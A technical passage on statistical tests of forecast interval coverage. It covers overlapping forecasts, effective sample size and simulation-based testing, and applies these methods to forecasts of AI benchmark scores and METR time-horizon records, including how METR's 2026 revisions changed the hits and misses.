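A test for intervals that are too narrow counts how many outcomes fall inside them. It rejects the method if a correct method would have a count that low or lower at most 5 percent of the time. For ten forecasts with 90 percent intervals, the test rejects at six or fewer, because a correct method scores six or fewer about 1.3 percent of the time and seven or fewer about 7 percent of the time. If the true coverage is only 70 percent, the method still scores seven or more about 65 percent of the time, so the test detects the shortfall only about 35 percent of the time.

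| Nominal coverage | Independent forecasts | Reject at this many hits or fewer | Chance of detecting a 10-point shortfall | Chance of detecting a 20-point shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 5 | 2 | 6% | 16% |
| 90% | 10 | 6 | 12% | 35% |
| 90% | 20 | 15 | 37% | 76% |
| 90% | 50 | 40 | 56% | 96% |
| 90% | 100 | 84 | 87% | Over 99% |
| 80% | 5 | 1 | 3% | 9% |
| 80% | 10 | 5 | 15% | 37% |
| 80% | 20 | 12 | 23% | 58% |
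| 80% | 50 | 34 | 43% | 90% |
| 80% | 100 | 72 | 70% | Over 99% |

The large improvement between ten and 20 forecasts for 90 percent intervals arises partly because misses come in whole numbers, which limits where the test can set its cutoff. With 20 forecasts, the test wrongly rejects a correct method 4.3 percent of the time, close to the permitted 5 percent. With ten, it does so much less often than permitted.

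If the errors are independent and normally distributed, and the central forecasts are unbiased, the tester can add up the squared normalized errors instead of counting hits. True coverage of 70 percent then means the errors are typically 1.59 times as large as predicted. A 5 percent test on the sum detects this 70 percent of the time with ten forecasts and 90 percent of the time with 20. But the test depends on the errors being normal, and one very large error can cause a rejection by itself.

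A compromise is to give each forecast several intervals, such as 50, 75 and 95 percent, and count how many outcomes fall in each band between them. LeDuc (2026), in *Calibration Assessment for Nested Uncertainty Sets*, tested this on simulated forecasts of a mass on a spring, using a model that left out part of the spring's behaviour. When the omission was moderate, the method found strong evidence of wrong coverage in 9 percent of trials with 20 forecasts, 64 percent with 200 and 98 percent with 2,000. The criterion for strong evidence was strict, and when nothing was omitted the method gave one false alarm in 1,000 trials with 20 forecasts and none with 200 or 2,000.

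The thresholds in the table also assume that the tester fixes the number of forecasts in advance. Someone who applies the 90 percent test after every new outcome and stops at the first rejection has about a 9 percent chance of rejecting a correct method within 20 forecasts.

### Forecasts that share future shocks

Forecast errors are rarely independent. Suppose a forecaster makes a one-year-ahead forecast every month. The error of the January forecast depends on the shocks of the next 12 months, and the error of the February forecast depends on 11 of the same shocks plus one new one. If the series is a random walk with known drift and constant volatility, the errors of forecasts made k months apart have a correlation of 1 − k/12, for k up to 12. The correlation is 0.92 for neighbouring months and reaches zero when the forecasts are made a year apart.

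Five years of monthly origins give 60 one-year forecasts, but at most about five of them, such as the five made in January, cover periods that don't overlap. Each monthly shock can affect 12 forecasts, so a jump larger than any of the intervals allow would produce up to 12 misses in a row. A tester who treated the 60 forecasts as independent would reject a nominal coverage of 90 percent at 11 misses, so that one jump could be enough to cause a rejection.

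The *effective sample size* is the number of independent forecasts that would give an equally precise estimate. For the average error, the effective sample size of the 60 monthly forecasts is about 5.4. For the coverage of 90 percent intervals it is about 11, because the correlation between neighbouring forecasts is only about 0.63 for hits, compared with 0.92 for errors. The overlapping forecasts therefore add some information to the five separate ones, but much less than the same number of independent forecasts would. A tester who treated all 60 as independent would reject a correct method roughly three or four times as often as the stated 5 percent.

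Even 11 is too high, because it holds only if the forecaster knows the drift and volatility. With a five-year training window, forecasts made a month apart share 59 of their 60 monthly changes, so their estimates of drift and volatility are almost the same. If those five years happen to be calm, the intervals will stay too narrow until the calm months drop out of the window.

Shared data can also make forecast errors correlated when the forecast periods don't overlap. For example, suppose a trend fitted to five yearly changes is used to forecast five years ahead, and a second forecast is made the same way when the first comes due. If S₁, S₂ and S₃ are the sums of the shocks in the three successive five-year periods, the first forecast extends a drift that includes S₁, so its error is S₂ − S₁. The second extends a drift that includes S₂, so its error is S₃ − S₂. Because S₂ raises one error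 and lowers the other, their correlation is −0.5. An unexpectedly fast fall in cost in the second period would make the first forecast too high, and extending that fall would tend to make the second too low.

### Shocks common to several series

Testing many technologies gives less information than it seems to if the same events affect them. An oil crisis, for example, can raise the costs of dozens of chemicals in the same year. If there are N series, and any two of them have a correlation of r between their hits at the same date, the effective sample size is

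N / (1 + (N − 1)r)

Farmer and Lafond's dataset includes 39 chemicals. Suppose, for illustration, that the errors of forecasts made for all 39 at the same date had a pairwise correlation of 0.5. For 90 percent intervals, the correlation between hits (outcomes that fall inside their intervals) would be about 0.16, and the 39 forecasts would estimate coverage about as precisely as five or six independent ones. Adding more chemicals would not raise that number much above six.

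Results at different lead times are correlated, so a method that passes at one, two and five years has not passed three independent tests. In *The Myth of Long-Horizon Predictability*, Boudoukh, Richardson and Whitelaw studied regressions that predict stock returns from slowly changing measures such as the dividend yield. When returns were unpredictable, the one-year estimates had a correlation of 99 percent with the two-year estimates and 94 percent with the five-year estimates. Technology forecasts will have different correlations.

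### Allowing for the dependence

The simplest remedy is to keep only forecasts for periods that don't overlap. The binomial calculations then apply, at least approximately, but five years of monthly forecasts are reduced to five yearly ones. This is the case in the first row of the table, where the test detects a 20-point shortfall 16 percent of the time. The result also depends on which of the 12 possible starting months is used, and a tester who tried them all could report the most flattering result.

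*Sequentially valid inference for probabilistic inflation forecasts* (Grob, Daniele and Ziegel, 2026) kept all 12 sets. It used a method from *Sequentially valid tests for forecast calibration* (2021) that measures evidence against calibration by the winnings from a bet. A bettor starts with one unit of money and bets against the forecasts, one outcome at a time. If the forecasts are calibrated, the bettor's money cannot grow on average, so a large total is evidence that they are not. For forecasts 12 months ahead, the method runs a separate bet on each of the 12 interleaved sets and averages the totals.

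This allows the tester to check every month without increasing the rate of false alarms, but the overlap raises the stake needed to reject. At one month ahead, a stake of 20 is enough to reject at the 5 percent level. At 12 months ahead, the average of the highest stakes reached has to be about 135. Grob and his co-authors still found strong failures in some models, concentrated around the financial crisis in the United States and the inflation surge after the pandemic in the euro area. Tests on the whole sample often missed such episodes, partly because forecasts that are too low in one period can cancel forecasts that are too high in a later one.

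*Block resampling* keeps the overlapping forecasts together. The tester cuts the record into blocks at least as long as the lead time, draws blocks at random with replacement to build artificial records, and calculates the coverage of each. The spread of these coverages estimates the uncertainty. With only five one-year blocks, however, there is little to resample. If one block contains all the misses, about a third of the artificial records will contain none.

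*Community Odour Reports as a Forecastable Sensor of Fugitive Emissions* (2026) tested several kinds of block resampling, with blocks of 7 to 112 days, and a related method called subsampling on real records. None of the intervals reached 94 percent coverage. Measured coverage ranged from 63 to 91 percent, depending on the quantity estimated. A tester who uses resampling to judge under-coverage may therefore get an uncertainty range that is itself too narrow.

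Economists often correct the standard error with a formula instead. The best-known method, Newey–West, adds estimates of the correlations between nearby observations. In simulations reported in *Overlapping data and hedge funds*, tests that used it had the wrong false-alarm rate even with 1,000 observations. Darvas (2008) found that, for a family of regressions on overlapping data, test distortions generally grow with more overlap and smaller samples.

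More cautious corrections leave tests with very few degrees of freedom. *Prediction intervals for economic fixed-event forecasts* (2022) compared methods using only 36 to 42 forecasts at each lead time, and the standard rule gave one of its corrected tests four degrees of freedom. This raises the t statistic needed for significance in a two-sided 5 percent test from 1.96 to 2.78.

### What pooling assumes

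Pooling normalized errors from many technologies adds forecasts without waiting more years, but it requires every technology to follow the same kind of random process. Farmer and Lafond let drift and volatility differ between technologies, but they assumed normal shocks, constant parameters and the same value of θ, which sets how much of one year's shock carries over to the next. They called this "a bold assumption" and defended it by showing that the pooled errors fit the model. That defence is incomplete because the pooled errors can fit well even if the model fails in opposite directions for different technologies.

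Someone who applies the pooled result to a new technology also has to assume that the technology resembles those in the pool. A test on chemicals and computer hardware can't establish this for a technology with a different source of progress. A tester who counts each series as separate evidence has to assume that the shocks are independent between series.

Short training windows cause another problem, because the forecaster sometimes gets a very low estimate of volatility by chance. Dividing an ordinary forecast error by that estimate gives an enormous normalized error. If shocks are independent, the expected squared normalized error is

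(m − 1)/(m − 3)

where m is the number of yearly changes. This is 1.15 for 16 changes and 2 for five, and with three changes it is infinite.

With five changes, the squared error has a finite expected value but infinite variance, because a t distribution with four degrees of freedom has no finite fourth moment. A few forecasts with tiny volatility estimates can therefore dominate an average over thousands of forecasts. The share of hits is more stable because each forecast counts as only one hit or one miss.

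### Simulating the whole test

Farmer and Lafond avoided having to calculate the dependence between overlapping forecasts. They simulated artificial copies of their dataset and ran the complete forecasting procedure on each copy:

1. Choose a value of θ to test.
2. For each of the 53 technologies, generate an artificial cost record of the same length as the real one, using that θ and the technology's estimated drift and volatility.
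3. Make the same forecasts as in the real test.
4. Pool the normalized errors and calculate the chosen statistic, such as the average squared error at each lead time or the distance from a Student t distribution.
5. Repeat with new random shocks. For the distance from the t distribution, they used 10,000 repetitions.
6. Find the share of copies whose statistic is at least as extreme as the real one. This share is the p-value.

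The artificial forecasts overlap in the same way as the real ones, and long records contribute the same large share of both pools. The comparison therefore accounts for within-series dependence and small samples without a separate formula for either. Errors in the estimated drift and volatility used to generate the copies don't affect the comparison, because the normalized forecast errors have the same distribution whatever those two values are. A tester could use the same procedure for the share of hits, or for a single series of 60 monthly forecasts.

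Farmer and Lafond simulated each technology's record separately and did not describe any shocks common to several technologies. If real technologies do share shocks, the pooled statistic would vary more between possible histories than it does between the simulated copies, and the paper's p-values of about 1 percent or less would overstate the evidence against θ = 0.25. A better simulation would draw correlated shocks for technologies in the same calendar year, but many of the records are too short to estimate the correlation.

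Their check on random halves of the dataset doesn't solve this problem, because both halves come from the same period of history. Kotharkar and Stein (2026), in *An Interpretable Low-Rank State-Space Model for Multi-Horizon Simulation*, make a similar point about temperature simulations tested over overlapping periods. They treat the variation between test periods as a measure of robustness, not as the variation expected from independent samples.

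### Passing a test is weak evidence of calibration

If seven of ten prediction intervals contain the outcome, a test at the 5 percent level does not reject a nominal coverage of 90 percent. The exact 95 percent confidence interval for the true coverage is 35 to 93 percent, so the test would not reject 40 percent either. A miscalibrated method is also more likely to pass when it is tested on fewer forecasts, so counting a pass as evidence of calibration would favor methods tested on little data.

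A Bayes factor, the ratio of the probabilities of the data under two hypotheses, can support calibration as well as count against it. The simplest version of LeDuc's test compares the hypothesis that true coverage is exactly 90 percent with one in which every coverage from 0 to 100 percent was equally likely beforehand. Nine hits in ten are 4.3 times as probable under the first hypothesis as under the second, but only 1.4 times as probable with a true coverage of 90 percent as with one of 80 percent. Most of the apparent support therefore comes from ruling out very low coverage that few people would have expected. LeDuc warns that results from small samples are especially sensitive to such prior assumptions.

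Exact calibration is also stricter than most users need. LeDuc suggests testing whether coverage is close enough, and gives an example tolerance that works out to 87 to 93 percent for a 90 percent interval and 76 to 84 percent for an 80 percent interval.

A tester can instead assume that the forecasts are badly calibrated and require evidence to reject that assumption. *Honest calibration assessment for binary outcome predictions* (2022) describes such a test for forecasts of yes-or-no events, and *Calibration Bands for Mean Estimates within the Exponential Dispersion Family* (2025) describes one for estimates of averages. For 90 percent prediction intervals, the tester could assume that true coverage is 80 percent or less. The following table gives the number of hits needed to reject that hypothesis at the 5 percent level, and how often a method with 90 percent true coverage would reach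 that number.

| Independent forecasts | Hits needed | Chance that a correct method succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | Impossible | 0% |
| 20 | 20 | 12% |
| 50 | 45 | 62% |
| 100 | 87 | 88% |

Even ten hits in ten are not enough to show that a method is calibrated, because a method with 80 percent coverage achieves that about 11 percent of the time. Forecasting a single series one year ahead would take 50 years to provide 50 separate outcomes. Positive evidence of calibration within a reasonable time therefore has to come from several series, and it depends on the assumptions needed to pool them.

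## Coverage tests on AI progress data

Most published tests of AI forecasts measure how close the central forecast came to the outcome, so they do not show whether an interval around it would have had the right coverage. Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) used this kind of accuracy test on six methods of forecasting language models' scores on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test problems.

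The study sorted 38 models by release date into four groups. It fitted each method to the first group to forecast the second, to the first two to forecast the third, and to the first three to forecast the fourth. The two most accurate methods work in two steps. A straight line predicts a model's general ability from its release date, and an S-shaped curve then converts that ability into a benchmark score. For record-setting models, the root-mean-square error was 8.2 percentage points with ability measured by a summary of other benchmark scores, and 9.5 points with ability measured by Elo, a rating based on users' votes between pairs of answers. Forecasting the score directly from the release date gave an error of 12.5 points.

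If the Elo method's errors were normal and unbiased, a 90 percent interval would extend about 16 points on either side of the forecast. But Pimpale and colleagues did not count how many scores fell inside any such interval. They also point out that some of their test windows lasted only two months, so the test provides little evidence about longer lead times.

Researchers have published 95 percent intervals for the dates when AI agents would reach certain scores on three benchmarks. SWE-bench Verified consists of software bugs to fix, Cybench of cybersecurity challenges, and RE-Bench of machine learning research tasks.

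| Threshold | Central forecast | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|
| 90 percent on SWE-bench Verified | March 2026 | October 2025 to September 2027 |
| 90 percent on Cybench | December 2026 | April 2026 to April 2029 |
| Expert baseline on RE-Bench | December 2026 | August 2025 to May 2033 |

These intervals come from bootstrapping, or refitting the curves to 10,000 random resamples of the data and recording when each fit crosses the threshold. Their spread mainly shows uncertainty about the position of the curve, so they are closer to confidence intervals than to prediction intervals. All three forecasts also extend the same trend in Elo, so if that trend sped up, all three dates would probably be too late.

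The SWE-bench interval contains the outcome if an agent first scored 90 percent between October 2025 and September 2027, but flaws in the benchmark affect whether 90 percent means what the forecasters intended. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026) reports that OpenAI audited 138 of the problems that models often failed, or 27.6 percent of the benchmark, and found that at least 59.4 percent of them had tests that reject correct solutions. Those flawed problems make up about 16 percent of the whole benchmark, so if their tests rejected every correct solution, an agent that solved every problem correctly would score about 84 percent at most.

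The audit also found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training. An agent could reach 90 percent partly by remembering the expected answers, while a more capable agent could fall short because the benchmark rejected its correct answers. A tester can still check whether the published score crossed 90 percent, but the date it did so would be weak evidence of when agents could first fix 90 percent of the bugs.

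### A test on open-weight models

In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) tested coverage on open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. For each of six benchmarks, they estimated a boundary that 98 percent of models should score at or below, given the amount of computation used to train the underlying model. This boundary is the upper limit of a one-sided prediction interval with nominal coverage of 98 percent.

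Each test used an S-shaped boundary fitted to the models from one period and counted how many models from the next period scored at or below it. There were four periods, the first ending in June 2024 and the other three being the quarters from July 2024 to March 2025, so each benchmark had three tests. On four of the six benchmarks, coverage stayed within two percentage points of 98 percent. On a benchmark of difficult mathematics problems, too many new models scored above the boundary in the earliest test. The same happened to a lesser extent on IFEval, which tests whether models follow instructions.

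An error of two percentage points in coverage is large relative to the nominal miss rate of 2 percent. Coverage of 96 percent would mean twice as many misses as expected, and coverage of 100 percent would mean none, yet both are within two points of the nominal 98 percent. An estimate of how often a new model will beat the boundary could therefore be wrong by a factor of two, even on a benchmark that did well in the test.

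Zhang and colleagues also calculated coverage errors for groups of models with similar training computation. The average error was 1.8 points on the models used for the fit and 2.2 points on the next period's models, so moving forward in time added little error. A constant boundary that ignored computation had an average error of 3.6 points on later models. Even an exact boundary would show some error in small groups, because the coverage measured in a group of 100 independent models would have a standard error of 1.4 points.

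The test covered only levels of computation that appeared in both periods, so it left out models trained with more computation than any earlier one. Forecasts of AI progress are usually about those models. Many of the tested models were also variants of the same underlying model, so they gave less information than the same number of independent models would. The results apply to forecasts for the following quarter, whereas Pimpale and colleagues forecast one to several years ahead.

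### Forecasting METR's records from early 2025

METR's time horizons allow a test on the most capable models, though with far fewer observations. *AI Doubling Rate*, an online course page, lists METR's original estimates with the models' release dates. METR added Claude 3.7 Sonnet to its published estimates on 4 April 2025. By then, 11 models had set a record time horizon on release: GPT-2, GPT-3, GPT-3.5, two versions of GPT-4, GPT-4o, two versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, o1-preview, o1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The record rose from 2.4 seconds in February 2019 to 56 minutes in February 2025.

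A trend regression on the logarithms of these 11 horizons gives a doubling time of 212 days, or about seven months. The prediction interval for GPT-5, released in August 2025, follows from the formula used earlier for the invented device:

1. The line reaches 70 minutes on GPT-5's release date.
2. The residual standard deviation is 0.356 on the natural logarithmic scale.
3. The release date is 2.22 years after the average date, and the sum of squared distances from that average is 40.1. The square-root term is √(1 + 1/11 + 2.22²/40.1), or 1.10.
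4. With nine degrees of freedom, the multiplier for a 90 percent interval is 1.833. The half-width is 1.833 × 0.356 × 1.10, or 0.72, which is a factor of 2.05.
5. Dividing and multiplying 70 minutes by that factor gives an interval from 34 to 143 minutes. METR's original estimate for GPT-5 was 138 minutes, just inside.

A forecaster in April 2025 also had a reason to use a shorter training window. According to the forum post *METR Time Horizons*, METR noted in its original report that progress might have sped up in 2024, although only six data points supported this. The six records from GPT-4o onward give a doubling time of 120 days.

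The following table compares the two windows, with all figures in minutes. The outcomes are METR's original estimates for the six models that set records later in 2025.

| Record | Outcome | All 11 records: 80% interval | All 11 records: 90% interval | Six records since 2024: 80% interval | Six records since 2024: 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 (April) | 94 | 28 to 82 | 24 to 98 | 55 to 120 | 47 to 140 |
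| Grok 4 (July) | 109 | 37 to 109 | 31 to 130 | 84 to 209 | 70 to 250 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 (August) | 114 | 40 to 119 | 34 to 142 | 95 to 250 | 79 to 302 |
| GPT-5 (August) | 138 | 40 to 120 | 34 to 143 | 96 to 254 | 80 to 307 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max (November) | 173 | 56 to 170 | 47 to 203 | 159 to 513 | 126 to 645 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November) | 289 | 57 to 172 | 48 to 206 | 163 to 531 | 129 to 669 |

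With all 11 records, the 80 percent intervals contain only one of the six outcomes. Grok 4's result falls outside its interval by less than a minute, which is within rounding error. The 90 percent intervals contain five of the six. With the shorter window, both sets of intervals contain every outcome.

Six forecasts can establish little about coverage, since raising nominal coverage by only ten points changes the number of hits from one to five. All six also extend the same fitted line, so they are closer to one or two independent observations than to six.

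A random walk with drift can use the same records if its formulas allow for irregular dates. The next table gives the results for both models and both windows. Interval scores are on the natural log scale, and lower is better.

| Model and training window | Hits at 80% | Hits at 90% | Mean score of 80% intervals | 90% interval for Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trend regression, 11 records | 1 of 6 | 5 of 6 | 2.45 | 48 minutes to 3.4 hours |
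| Trend regression, six records | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 1.00 | 2.2 to 11 hours |
| Random walk, 11 records | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 1.58 | 35 minutes to 9 hours |
| Random walk, six records | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 2.28 | 35 minutes to 48 hours |

Three of the four methods have perfect coverage, but their intervals differ greatly in width. The random walk fitted to six records gives an interval from half an hour to two days for a model released nine months later, and it scores almost as badly as the regression that missed five times. The regression on six records does best because the faster growth of 2024 continued through 2025. Someone choosing among the four methods now would pick that regression because of these outcomes, so the same outcomes can't also test the choice.

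### Moving the origin forward

A rolling-origin test refits the model whenever METR publishes a new record. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* includes a log of when each estimate appeared, which shows what a forecaster could have known on each date. The test also has to use horizons from the original series, whose values seem to have changed little before 2026. For example, METR's page still quotes an early figure of 2 hours and 17 minutes for GPT-5, one minute less than the value in its later table.

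The table gives 80 percent intervals in minutes for the next record, or the next two when METR published both on the same day.

| Origin | Next record | All earlier records | Latest six records | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 April 2025 | o3 | 28 to 82 | 55 to 120 | 94 |
| 16 April | Grok 4 | 40 to 126 | 95 to 175 | 109 |
| 20 July | Claude Opus 4.1 | 47 to 146 | 111 to 187 | 114 |
| 20 July | GPT-5 | 47 to 147 | 112 to 189 | 138 |
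| 6 August | GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 75 to 230 | 157 to 273 | 173 |
| 19 November | Claude Opus 4.5 | 80 to 238 | 144 to 243 | 289 |

The expanding window now covers four of six outcomes, and the six-record window covers five. With 90 percent intervals, both cover five. Claude Opus 4.5 is above the interval in every case, even at 90 percent, where the upper limit is 281 minutes for the expanding window and 270 minutes for the six-record window.

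Updating the forecast made it worse for that model. In April, the six-record regression gave a median of 294 minutes for the model's release date, which was almost exactly right. The records from the middle of 2025 then rose more slowly, so by November the estimated doubling time had lengthened to about 180 days and the median had fallen to 187 minutes.

Irregular release dates cause a different problem for the random walk. Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-5 came out two days apart, and GPT-5's measured horizon was 21 percent longer. The random-walk formula treats this difference as two days of very high volatility, so this pair alone raises the estimated yearly volatility from 0.79 to 1.00. Three months later, METR published its result for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max five days before Claude Opus 4.5 came out. Because the formula expects almost no change in five days, the 90 percent interval for Claude Opus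 4.5 was only 144 to 215 minutes. Most of the difference between two models released in the same week must come from the models themselves or from measurement error, and neither shrinks to zero as the gap between releases gets shorter.

Testing only records also biases the results upward. A model sets a record only if its horizon exceeds every earlier one, so the next record cannot be below the current one. When METR published o3's horizon of 94 minutes, the expanding regression gave roughly a three-quarters probability that the next record would be below 94, which was impossible. All six outcomes were above the regression's median, partly because of this selection. A fairer target would be the longest horizon METR has published by a fixed date, such as the end of each quarter. That would also make the lead times equal, although the same record would sometimes count for several quarters in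 a row.

Even that target depends on what METR chooses to measure. METR warns that it does not list all of the most capable models. The August 2026 copy of its list had no estimates for Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 or GPT-5.5. A missing model could have set a record, so a forecast of the best AI system is harder to score than a forecast of METR's next published record.

### What the later revisions changed

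In January 2026, METR replaced its original estimates (METR, 2026). It increased the number of tasks from 170 to 228, doubled the number that take people at least eight hours, and switched testing software. It re-estimated 14 of the 33 models. The estimates for the two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35 and 57 percent, while those for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 rose by 55 and 11 percent.

Three of the 2025 records have both original and revised estimates and were records under both. The table repeats the April 2025 regression for these three, using all 11 records and 90 percent intervals. METR did not re-estimate the three models before GPT-4, so the revised fit uses their original estimates. All figures are in minutes.

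| Record | Original interval | Original outcome | Revised interval | Revised outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 24 to 98 | 94, hit | 13 to 87 | 121, miss |
| GPT-5 | 34 to 143 | 138, hit | 18 to 126 | 214, miss |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 48 to 206 | 289, miss | 25 to 180 | 320, miss |

The same method's intervals cover two of the three outcomes on the original data and none on the revised data. The revision lowered the older models' horizons, which lowered the forecasts, and it raised the outcomes. The revised outcomes would also fall outside the original intervals. The intervals from the regression on the six records since 2024 cover all three outcomes on either version of the data.

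Someone who tests the method today using only the current table would get a different result from someone who recorded the forecasts in April 2025.

Most of this change does not show up in METR's long-run doubling time, which METR reports as 196 days for the full series in both versions. But between versions, the estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, and the estimate since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89. A forecaster who extrapolated only the recent trend would have noticed a large change.

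The 2026 records exist only in the revised series. A regression on the 11 revised records from GPT-4 to Claude Opus 4.5, as METR published them on 29 January 2026, gives an 80 percent interval of 2.7 to 14.4 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released that February. METR's first published estimate was 14.5 hours, just above the upper limit. In March, METR corrected a curve-fitting mistake, which lowered the estimate to 12 hours, clearly inside the interval.

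The forecasts made in April 2025 can also be compared with these later models, although their lead times are then about a year:

- GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, first had a published horizon of about 6.6 hours. It is above the 90 percent interval from all 11 records, which ends at 3.6 hours, and inside the six-record interval of 2.3 to 12.6 hours.
- Claude Opus 4.6, at 12 hours, is far above the first interval, which ends at 4.4 hours, and inside the six-record interval of 3 to 19 hours.
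- For an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, released in April 2026, METR could say only that the horizon was probably at least 16 hours. This is far enough above the first interval, which ends at about 5 hours, to count as a miss. The six-record interval runs from about 4 to 29 hours, so its result is unknown.

These comparisons combine original training data with revised outcomes. Using revised estimates for the training data as well gives the same hits and misses.

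### Error bars and tasks that are too short

METR's error bars are often as wide as the forecast intervals. For GPT-5, METR's original 95 percent range was 68 to 281 minutes. If the measurement error is roughly normal on the logarithmic scale, that range corresponds to a standard deviation of 0.36. The six records in the shorter regression have a standard deviation of only 0.18 around the fitted line. If the models' errors were independent and as large as their error bars, the records should scatter more than they do.

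This is probably because the models share most of their measurement error. METR calculates the ranges by resampling groups of tasks, then tasks, then attempts, so each range includes uncertainty from the choice of tasks. But METR tests all the models on nearly the same tasks. If those tasks are unusually easy for AI systems, all the estimates are too high and the fitted line moves up with them, so the models' distances from the line barely change.

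An interval fitted to those distances therefore predicts the next estimate on the same tasks. It doesn't include any error from changing the tasks, as METR did in January 2026. GPT-5's estimate rose 55 percent in that revision, or 0.44 on the logarithmic scale, which is more than twice the scatter of the six records. Widening the interval by the full error bar would be safer for predicting an estimate on new tasks, but it would overstate the uncertainty about the next model on the old ones.

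The newest models also complete most of the tasks, so their horizons depend more on how METR analyses the results. None of the roughly 230 tasks takes longer than 30 hours, and METR describes measurements above 16 hours as unreliable with its current tasks. As of January 2026, people had been timed on only five of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and the other lengths were estimated.

METR examined how much the 12-hour estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 would change under reasonable alternative methods. Leaving out tasks whose descriptions are public lowers it to 7 hours and 11 minutes. Errors in the task lengths also tend to push the estimate up, because METR has probably overestimated the lengths of the tasks that appear longest. Correcting for this on the private tasks gives estimates of 5 to 6 hours, depending on the curve used, though the correction is very uncertain.

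These changes affect some coverage results but not others. For Claude Opus 4.6, the 90 percent interval from all 11 records ended at 4.4 hours, so even the lowest of these estimates, 5 hours and 9 minutes, is a miss. The six-record interval of 3 to 19 hours contains all of them. But the rolling forecast for Claude Opus 4.5 missed by only eight minutes at 90 percent, which is tiny compared with METR's original range for the model, 110 to 1,268 minutes. Reporting such cases as uncertain is more accurate than counting them as hits or misses.

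Converting old estimates to the new scale is unreliable. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (Costa, 2026) compared the original and revised horizons of seven models. If METR had multiplied every horizon by the same factor, a plot of the revised logarithms against the original ones would have a slope of 1. Costa estimated 1.21, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.02 to 1.39. At that slope, a tenfold difference between two models' original horizons becomes a 16-fold difference on the revised scale, so the revision also makes progress look faster. Seven models are too few to measure the slope well. Costa calculated that detecting a 10 percent departure from a slope of 1 would take about 31 models with similar scatter.

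Costa made this comparison in an audit of public evidence on AI progress, based on a selected sample of 62 AI systems. Of its 71 substantive measurements, 52 came from METR's revised time horizons. The other 19 add little independent support. He calculated that the evidence is as concentrated as if it came from fewer than two equally important sources. Pooling more of METR's estimates adds forecasts, but the estimates share the same tasks and many of the same errors.

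Forecasters can't easily replace release dates with training computation, because only seven of the 62 systems in the audit had both an estimate of training computation and a METR time horizon. Developers of closed models often don't publish the computation they used, and none of the open-weight models in the sample had a METR horizon.

### Faster growth and rival curves

The longer training window failed mainly because growth sped up, and a separate measure shows a similar change. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) combined scores from 38 benchmarks into a single scale of model capability. Ho, Denain and colleagues found that a straight line fitted to the record-setting models up to September 2024 would have slightly underestimated capability over the following year. They attribute this to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before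 answering. They did not score prediction intervals, and they deliberately chose a forecast origin just before those models appeared, so their example is closer to a worst case than to a typical forecast.

Ho and colleagues fitted two lines instead of one and found a break in April 2024, after which capability grew 1.95 times as fast. But when they ran the same method on simulated data with no acceleration, it detected one 38 percent of the time on average, and between 14 and 54 percent depending on the noise and the length of the record. A forecaster who dropped older data whenever the method detected an acceleration would often discard useful data. The good results for the six-record window come from one period in which the acceleration turned out to be real.

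A past acceleration also may not continue. *METR Time Horizons* estimated in early 2026 that horizons were doubling about every 3.5 months, but expected growth to slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) took up a large share of computing budgets. If growth does slow, an interval based on the recent records would be too high. METR's current tasks may not reveal the slowdown, because they can't measure the strongest models precisely enough to distinguish a four-month doubling time from a seven-month one.

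The shape of the trend is also uncertain. *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* reanalysed the revised data with a model that lets tasks of equal length differ in difficulty, and compared four curves for ability over time. The linear curve gives a constant doubling time, the quadratic curve accelerates, the power-law curve can accelerate or slow down, and the saturating curve levels off. All four fit the existing data about equally well but give very different dates for reaching future horizons. The ranges below are 95 percent credible intervals for the date when each curve crosses a threshold.

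| Curve | 50% horizon of one month | 50% horizon of 125 years |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | March 2028 to May 2029 | June 2031 to October 2033 |
| Quadratic | March 2027 to October 2028 | July 2028 to March 2032 |
| Power law | May 2027 to January 2029 | December 2028 to January 2033 |
| Saturating | Almost never | Almost never |

Each range is valid only if its curve is correct. The quadratic curve's average date for a 125-year horizon is December 2029, a year and a half before the linear curve's range begins. A forecaster who picked the linear curve because it fits well would almost certainly miss an outcome that is typical under an equally good fit. The author adds that all the ranges are too narrow because the model treats the measured task lengths as exact.

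Older data narrow the choice of curve somewhat. METR compared curves on models from 2019 to March 2025 and found that exponential growth, the linear curve in the table, fitted much better than a hyperbola, which accelerates towards infinity at a fixed date. In the discussion below the reanalysis, a reader familiar with METR's data suggested that most of the rival curves would fit the early models badly. The author then added those models, and the four fits were still close, though a single smooth curve fitted poorly around a visible bend where growth sped up. METR also notes that before growth has started to slow, small changes in the data can move a fitted ceiling enormously, which is a reason to distrust any such estimate.

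It will become possible to test the curves against each other between 2027 and 2029, when they forecast that AI will reach a one-month time horizon. Scoring those forecasts will first require a new set of longer tasks, because a month of work is well over 100 hours, several times longer than the longest task METR now uses.

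## Widening intervals with past forecast errors

If a formula's intervals are too narrow, a forecaster can instead set their width from the errors that the same method made in the past. Those errors already include the effects of estimated parameters and a wrong model, which formulas often leave out. Williams and Goodman proposed this in 1971, and Chatfield reports that they got promising results on monthly numbers of business telephone lines. Their method has three steps:

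1. Run a rolling-origin test, adding one observation to the training data at each step, and record the errors at each lead time.
2. Sort the errors at each lead time and find the quantiles that match the nominal coverage. An 80 percent interval uses the 10th and 90th percentiles.
3. Add those two errors to the new forecast to get its limits.

The two limits can lie at different distances from the forecast, which helps when the errors are lopsided. The errors on the telephone data looked more like a gamma distribution, which has one long tail, than a normal distribution.

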